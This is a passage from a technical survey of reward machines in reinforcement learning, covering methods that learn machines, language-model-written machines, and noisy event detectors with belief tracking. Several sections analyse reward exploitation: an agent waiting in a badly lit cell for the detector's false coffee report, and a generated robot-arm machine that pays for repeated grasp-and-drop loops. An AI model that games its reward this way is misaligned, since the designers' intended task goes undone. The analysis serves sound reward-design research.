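An agent's traces can also become less useful as it improves. Parac and colleagues point out that a policy trained on an existing machine mostly produces near-optimal runs. The agent may complete the task along the same path every time and never produce the incomplete and dead-end traces that reveal intermediate states and other paths. The researchers therefore add traces generated from the existing machine when they relearn it.

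A learned machine may classify every trace correctly and still not match what the designer wanted. LHRM assumes that the environment classifies traces correctly, so if the test for a finished book ignores lava, the learned machine will too. Even if the environment's classifications are right, the machine can be wrong about situations the agent never reached. A designer should therefore check a learned machine with the same test traces and searches as a handwritten one. The learned BOOK root is small enough to read, but a machine with 93 edges is harder to read.

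According to *FORM* (2025), learning a machine with ILASP quickly becomes infeasible as the number of states, events or alternatives in a formula grows. *FORM* instead learns machines whose edges are labelled with first-order logic formulas.

### Learning a machine from an expert's behaviour

LHRM needs an environment that signals success and failure. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need these signals. The learner is given a model of the environment, the event that belongs to each state, and observations of an expert's behavior, but not the rewards or the expert's machine state.

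Their method compares behaviour in the same place after different histories. In the cell directly above the office, for example, an expert steps down if it has coffee and goes up to fetch some if it doesn't, so the two histories must have led to different machine states. Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint for a solver, which decides where every event leads from every machine state. For a patrol of four places with a four-state machine, this takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 yes-or-no variables. The solver looks for the smallest machine that satisfies all these constraints, and a second step finds rewards that explain the behaviour.

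Shehab and colleagues prove that this recovers the true machine up to policy equivalence, provided that the learner knows the expert's behaviour for long enough histories. Two machines are policy-equivalent if they lead to the same optimal behaviour after every history that can occur in the environment, so the learner cannot tell them apart however much it observes. For example, potential-based reward shaping changes the rewards but not the optimal policy, so the learner cannot infer from the policy whether the designer used shaping. The locked room causes the same difficulty here as it does for LHRM. An equivalent machine is enough to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same environment, but it may lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

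*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) also removes the need to know the events. Its method learns the labelling function together with the machine, using only the expert's states and choice of actions, so the solver also decides which event each state belongs to.

They prove that histories of length |S| × u² are sufficient, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of machine states. For the office grid, with 108 positions and four machine states, this is 108 × 4² = 1,728 steps. Nobody could collect every history of that length, so the active version extends trajectories a little at a time and queries the expert's behaviour only on selected extensions. The demonstrations are limited to small gridworlds, and both methods learn a single flat machine.

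The 2026 method does not name the events it finds. The solver can establish that the expert has to visit one group of cells before another, but a person has to look at the map to see that the first group is the coffee and the second is the office.

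## Using language and vision models to write machines and detect events

LHRM can learn a machine only after the agent has completed the task many times. A designer who can describe the task in words can get a machine more quickly by having a language model write it. Either way, the agent needs a detector for the events. Outside a simulator, the detector is usually a neural network that processes camera images and sometimes makes mistakes.

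### Writing a machine from a description

*ARM-FM* gives a language model a description of the task and a picture of the environment. The model writes a reward machine, along with a short Python function to detect each event and an English instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". In each round, a second model, the critic, reviews the draft, and the first model revises it. A person can replace the critic in any round.

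GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote most of the machines. People had to correct some of them:

| Environment | What a person corrected |
|---|---|
| DoorKey (get a key, open a door) | nothing |
| BlockedUnlockPickup (also move a ball out of the way) | nothing |
| Craftium (mine a diamond in a 3D world like Minecraft) | nothing |
| UnlockPickup | the machine had no edge for dropping the key |
| KeyCorridor | the machine had too few intermediate rewards |
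| Meta-World (a robot arm) | the rewards led the arm to grasp the object and leave it where it was |

Two of the three corrections concerned rewards, which a description of a task rarely mentions.

In a larger test, open-weight models of various sizes wrote machines for 1,000 small gridworld tasks, and another language model judged the results. Larger models did better, and some models were better at writing machines than event functions. Nobody corrected these machines or compared them with handwritten ones, so the reliability of the scores depends on how accurate the judge was.

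A designer should still run the checks for handwritten machines on generated ones, as an example printed in *ARM-FM* shows. Its machine for a robot arm gives 0.2 for approaching the object, 0.4 for grasping it and −0.4 for losing the grip, which returns the machine to its initial state. Each round of approaching, grasping and dropping earns 0.2. Without discounting, fifteen rounds earn 3.0, more than the 2.9 that the machine gives for going straight through all its stages. *ARM-FM* proves that its rewards preserve the optimal policy if no cycle has a positive total, and states that all its machines meet this condition. The robot arm's machine does not, and a cycle search would have found the fault.

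The event functions need checking too. In one task, the function for "entered the goal room" tests whether the agent is in the five leftmost columns of the grid, which works only if the goal room is always in those columns.

The training results are nevertheless strong. On three long MiniGrid tasks, an agent with a generated machine earned almost the maximum reward, while ordinary deep Q-learning, deep Q-learning with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose actions directly made no progress. In Craftium, the agent learned to collect wood, stone, iron and a diamond in turn. On the robot arm, the generated machine raised the success rate on most tasks. The experiments did not include handwritten machines for comparison, so they are better evidence that intermediate rewards help than that the generated machines are good.

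The English instructions help the agent reuse what it has learned. A language model turns each instruction into a list of numbers, and the policy takes this list as input instead of an arbitrary state number. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" give similar lists, so practice on one helps with the other. An agent trained on two tasks could complete a third that combined their subtasks, without further training. In a hierarchy of reward machines, options share a network only if their goals are equivalent, whereas here the agent can reuse what it learns on one subtask for others with similar descriptions.

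### Merging machines for the subtasks

In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) split the writing of reward machines into smaller steps. A language model first lists the events needed for all the tasks in an environment. For each task, it then writes a separate machine for every part the agent can complete independently. A program merges these into one flat machine by tracking all of them at once.

For example, a task might be to open a locked drawer and a locked window. The drawer's machine has three states (locked, unlocked and open), and so does the window's, so the merged machine has up to 3 × 3 = 9 states. The agent can unlock both before it opens either, which a call stack would not allow. But merging five such machines would give up to 3⁵ = 243 states.

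Parac and Ardon tested this on twelve tasks, with ten attempts at each, using the model Gemma-4-31B. They compared the results with machines written by experts:

| What the model had to write | Correct machines |
|---|---|
| one machine for the whole task, with the events given | 87 of 120 |
| separate machines for the parts, with the events given | 120 of 120 |
| the events and separate machines for the parts | 114 of 120 |

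Splitting the task helped on the three robot tasks with several valid orders, where the model never wrote a correct machine for the whole task. The six failures in the last row were malformed machines, such as non-deterministic ones, which an automatic check can catch.

For these scores, a machine counted as correct if it accepted the same shortest sequences of labels as the expert's, up to a length of 15. This test does not check the rewards and cannot distinguish a rejecting state from a trap. The prompts also contained a good deal of expert knowledge. For the task of picking up coloured objects, for instance, they explained which events could occur together and when to add edges to a rejecting state. Parac and Ardon trained their agents on the experts' machines, so their training results do not measure the effect of mistakes in the generated ones.

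### Specifying how a task is done

A machine that rewards only completed stages leaves the agent free to choose how it completes them. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, have a language model write two extra reward functions for an agent that already has a set of options:

- r_H(o⁻, s, o) rewards the choice of option o in state s when the previous option was o⁻. It can express a preference about the order of subtasks.
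- r_L(s, o, a) rewards action a while the agent is following option o. It can express a preference about how the agent carries out a subtask.

The agent adds these to its ordinary rewards for completing the task and its parts. GPT-4o wrote 24 candidates for each setting. The researchers discarded those that did not run or that kept the agent from completing the task. The table gives the share of the remaining policies that followed the preferences perfectly, compared with policies trained on one generated reward that depends only on the state and action:

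| Environment | Preference | Two-level reward | Single reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| rescue | deliver all supplies of one type first; avoid hazards while carrying them | 69% | 12.5% |
| household | alternate between apples and eggs; keep away from a stool when moving an egg | 62.5% | 0% |
| salad | chop the vegetables in a given order | 93% | 10% |

Thirty people also watched videos from the rescue and salad environments without knowing which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the two-level agents 4.76 for finishing one type of supply first, compared with 2.42 for the other agents. For the chopping order, the ratings were 4.47 and 1.70.

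The comparison provides little evidence about flat reward machines, because the single reward had no memory. A flat machine can record whether the last delivery was an apple or an egg, so it could express the preference for alternating. The prompts also differed, since the two-level method received a separate description of each kind of preference, while the single reward was based on one combined description.

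Preferences such as "keep away from the stool on the way to an egg" are harder to express with any reward machine, because they depend on what the agent is trying to do, while a machine's transitions depend only on events. In a hierarchy, the option stack records what the agent is trying to do, so a designer could add a reward like r_L to the options, for example to keep the agent off a carpet while it carries a rabbit to the workbench. Like policy intervention, this would make the workbench network harder to share.

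### One false report can be enough

If a detector wrongly reports coffee on 1% of steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. One false report moves the coffee reward machine from u₀ to u₁, and no edge leads back, so the agent heads for the office without coffee. To keep this risk below 5% over 100 steps, the detector could make a false report on at most about one step in 2,000.

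A missed event is often less serious. If the detector misses the coffee, the agent can step onto it again. But if the detector misses a broken decoration, the agent can still collect the full reward for a failed task.

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects rare events. In an 8 × 8 gridworld, Parac and Ardon used Gemma to detect when the agent was on a circle. Gemma's answers were right for 99.4% of the images, but 11.5% of its detections were false, because the agent was on a circle in only 4.3% of the images.

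They also measured the effect of random errors by flipping each event in the label with a fixed probability. The task was to visit six objects, with the red ones before the blue ones and the blue ones before the green ones:

| Chance of flipping each event | Episodes in which the machine state became wrong | Success rate when the agent trusted the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 84% |
| 2% | 46% | 55% |
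| 5% | 75% | 16% |

### When the policy seeks out the errors

Random errors are not the worst case, because training can teach the agent where the detector fails. Suppose that the detector also determines the reward during training. Fetching real coffee and delivering it takes 15 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it returns 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23. Next to the office is a badly lit cell in which the detector reports coffee on 10% of steps. An agent in that cell can wait for a false report and then step into the office. If p is the chance of a false report on each step, the expected return is

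pγ / (1 − (1 − p)γ) = 0.09 / 0.19 ≈ 0.47.

Waiting is worth twice as much as fetching the coffee, and it stays better as long as p is above about 3.3%. The detector's average error rate across the building could still be well below 1%. The problem would barely show up in a test on images from random walks, but the trained agent would spend most of its time in that cell.

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) first train a detector on recorded runs in which every event is correctly labelled. The agent can then train on any reward machine that uses the same events, with the detector providing both the machine state and the reward. Nobody has to program a detector or a reward for each new task. In an image-based gridworld and a simulated robot environment, agents learned behaviour that never appeared in the recordings. But the agent treats the detector's output as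 true, so where the detector is wrong, the policy that is optimal in training may be wrong too.

The same method also rewards progress towards an event before it happens. It learns an estimate of progress for each event, and for a formula joined by "and" it takes the lowest estimate. Parac and Ardon, who use this rule, found it can overestimate progress. For example, an agent standing between a red circle and a green triangle is close to something red and close to a triangle, so the estimate for "red ∧ triangle" is high even if the only red triangle is far away.

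### Tracking a belief over machine states

A cautious agent can keep a probability for every machine state instead of committing to one. This set of probabilities is called a belief. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, compared three ways of tracking the machine state:

| Method | What the detector estimates | How the agent uses it |
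|---|---|---|
| naive | one label per step | updates the machine as if the label were correct |
| independent belief updating | a probability for each label | updates the belief, treating every step as new evidence |
| temporal dependency modelling | a probability for each machine state, given everything observed so far | takes this as the belief |

With independent updating, the new probability of machine state u is

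b′(u) = sum of b(v) × P(σ), over all states v and labels σ with δ(v, σ) = u.

Here b(v) is the old probability of state v, and P(σ) is the detector's probability for label σ.

Their main example is a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but cannot tell gold from worthless pyrite. Suppose it digs in a cell that has a 30% chance of containing gold. Independent updating gives a 30% chance that the robot has gold after one dig, 1 − 0.7² = 51% after a second dig in the same cell, and 97% after ten. The true chance is still 30%, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't. The formula treats the detector's errors as independent when they are linked.

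Independent updating also cannot move belief back from a state with no return edge, even if a later observation proves that the event that led there never happened. Li and colleagues prove that when the agent cannot see the whole environment, only temporal dependency modelling can always represent the correct belief.

In their experiments, the agents received the true rewards during training and had to rely on detectors only for the machine state. This rules out the kind of false reward in the coffee example, but the agents still learned to act on detector errors:

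- In the gold mine, the naive agent often dug up pyrite from a nearby cell that the detector rated as 60% likely to be gold, then went straight to the depot. With independent updating, the agent dug in the same cell over and over.
- In a driving task, the agent had only a forward-facing camera. The naive agent often reversed through a red light, where it could not see the colour.
- In a cleaning task, the agent with independent updating often stayed in the hall. Each chore had a small chance of being done already, and the belief added up this chance on every step until the kitchen seemed clean.

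With temporal dependency modelling, the robot dug in several cells, which raised its chance of having gold. This method performed almost as well as an agent with perfect labels in all four environments, including one in which a robot had to identify a pillar by its colour. A recurrent network without access to the reward machine's structure made little progress in any of them.

The drawback is that the detectors need labelled training data. In the three environments with neural networks, Li and colleagues trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes each, with the correct machine state recorded at every step. A new task needs a new estimator because its machine has different states, whereas a detector of single events works for any machine that uses those events. In the driving task, GPT-4o detected events almost as well as a specially trained network, but it supplied labels only for the naive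 method and independent updating.

### A vision model as a noisy detector

In *RM-VLM*, the detector is a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Parac and Ardon ask it about one event at a time, such as whether the drawer is open. Querying it on every step would be too slow, so they train a small network to reproduce its answers.

Their belief update uses three kinds of knowledge: how often the detector misses or invents each event, which events can occur together, and which events are possible in each machine state. Suppose that the agent has to reach something red in the 8 × 8 grid. Six of the 64 cells contain an object, and every object has both a colour and a shape. The detector finds 90% of true events and falsely reports 5% of absent ones. It now reports "red" but no shape:

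| What may be true | Chance before the report | Chance of this report if so | Chance after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty cell | 58/64 | 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.041 | 94% |
| red object | 2/64 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.077 | 6% |
| object of another colour | 4/64 | 0.05 × 0.1² × 0.95² ≈ 0.0005 | under 0.1% |

A machine that treated the label as correct would have accepted immediately. If the detector reports both "red" and "circle", the chance that the agent has reached something red rises to 84%.

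The reward is the change in the expected total reward the agent has earned so far. If the machine gives 1 for reaching red and 0 otherwise, this is the change in the probability that the agent has succeeded. The lone report of "red" therefore earns about 0.06 instead of 1, so the agent gains much less from a false report.

This does not remove the incentive completely, because the update still treats errors on different steps as independent. If the agent stayed in place and the detector repeated the same mistake, the belief would keep rising, as it does in the gold mine. With the numbers above, and the same chances of each label before and after success, eleven identical reports would raise the probability of success to about 50%. The errors that Parac and Ardon deliberately added were independent, so the test did not cover repeated mistakes of this kind.

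On a simulated robot arm, the full update helped most where the labels were least reliable:

| Task | Naive | Independent updating | Full update | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open the drawer and the window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| put a cube in the drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

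The network that supplied the labels correctly judged whether the window was fully open in only 58% of images, while always answering "no" would have been right in 64%. The agent could still learn to open the window because the machine had an extra state for "unlocked", which the network detected with 98% accuracy. The two simpler methods used machines without these extra states, so the table measures the combined effect of the states and the update. Closing and locking remained difficult with the main learning algorithm, but another algorithm reached 92% with the same kind of labels.

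Parac and Ardon also compared their agents with agents that had no reward machine, including some whose reward came from querying the vision model about the whole task. Their agents succeeded between 53% and 100% of the time on the twelve tasks and did better than the alternatives on every one. The alternatives' best result on any task was 73%. A vision model can recognise an open drawer in a single image, but the reward machine has to keep track of which objects the agent has already visited, because a single image doesn't show this.

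The method requires some correctly labelled runs to estimate the detector's error rates. These estimates don't have to be exact. In the task with six objects, assuming half the true rate didn't hurt performance, and assuming twice the true rate lowered it by only two percentage points when the true rate was 2%. But when the true rate was 5%, assuming 10% made the belief too vague, and the agent never completed the task.

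### Learning a machine from unreliable labels

Detector errors also affect learned machines. If a trace contains a false report of coffee, a learner that must explain every trace may add a state or an edge just to account for that report. Parac and colleagues address this with Prob-IRM, which uses ILASP to learn a flat machine from noisy traces.

Prob-IRM first estimates how likely each reported event is to be real. Suppose that the coffee is in one of 108 cells, the agent is equally likely to be in any of them, and the detector has the same error rates as above. A report of coffee is then correct with a probability of

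(1/108 × 0.9) / (1/108 × 0.9 + 107/108 × 0.05) ≈ 14%.

Each trace has a penalty for being left unexplained, and ILASP looks for the machine with the lowest total of rule length and penalties. For example, if a doubtful trace has a penalty of 1 and explaining it would add 3 to the length of the rules, ILASP leaves it unexplained. More certain traces have higher penalties, so they influence the machine more. Prob-IRM learns a new machine when the agent produces a trace that the current machine probably misclassifies.

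In discrete and continuous environments with various levels of noise, agents trained with Prob-IRM performed about as well as agents with handwritten machines and better than a recurrent network without a machine.

### What noisy events would do to a hierarchy

Nobody has yet tested these methods on machines that call each other. *ARM-FM*, *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Prob-IRM and the methods of Li and colleagues all use flat machines. The sub-task machines in *RM-VLM* run in parallel and are merged into a flat machine before training. Parac and Ardon leave hierarchies to future work. Qian and colleagues' method makes decisions at two levels but doesn't use reward machines.

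The methods for writing machines should carry over to hierarchies fairly easily. A language model that can write separate machines for the drawer and the window could also write PAPER and LEATHER, and a program could check the contexts on the calls.

Belief tracking is harder to transfer. The agent would need a probability for every hierarchy state, including the call stack, which means 1,025 probabilities for the doubling hierarchy of height 10. The option stack would also need a new rule for interruptions, because an option currently ends when the hierarchy state changes, and a belief can change slightly on every step.

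Shared networks could also spread a detector's mistakes from one task to another. If the detector reports sugarcane at a patch of reeds, the sugarcane network gets a reward of 1 for going there, so the agent learns to treat the reeds as a goal. PAPER and SUGAR both use this network, and BOOK, MAP, BOOKQUILL, MILKBUCKETSUGAR and CAKE call one or both of them, directly or through another machine. The machines' buffers would not correct the error, because they would store each trip to the reeds as a success.
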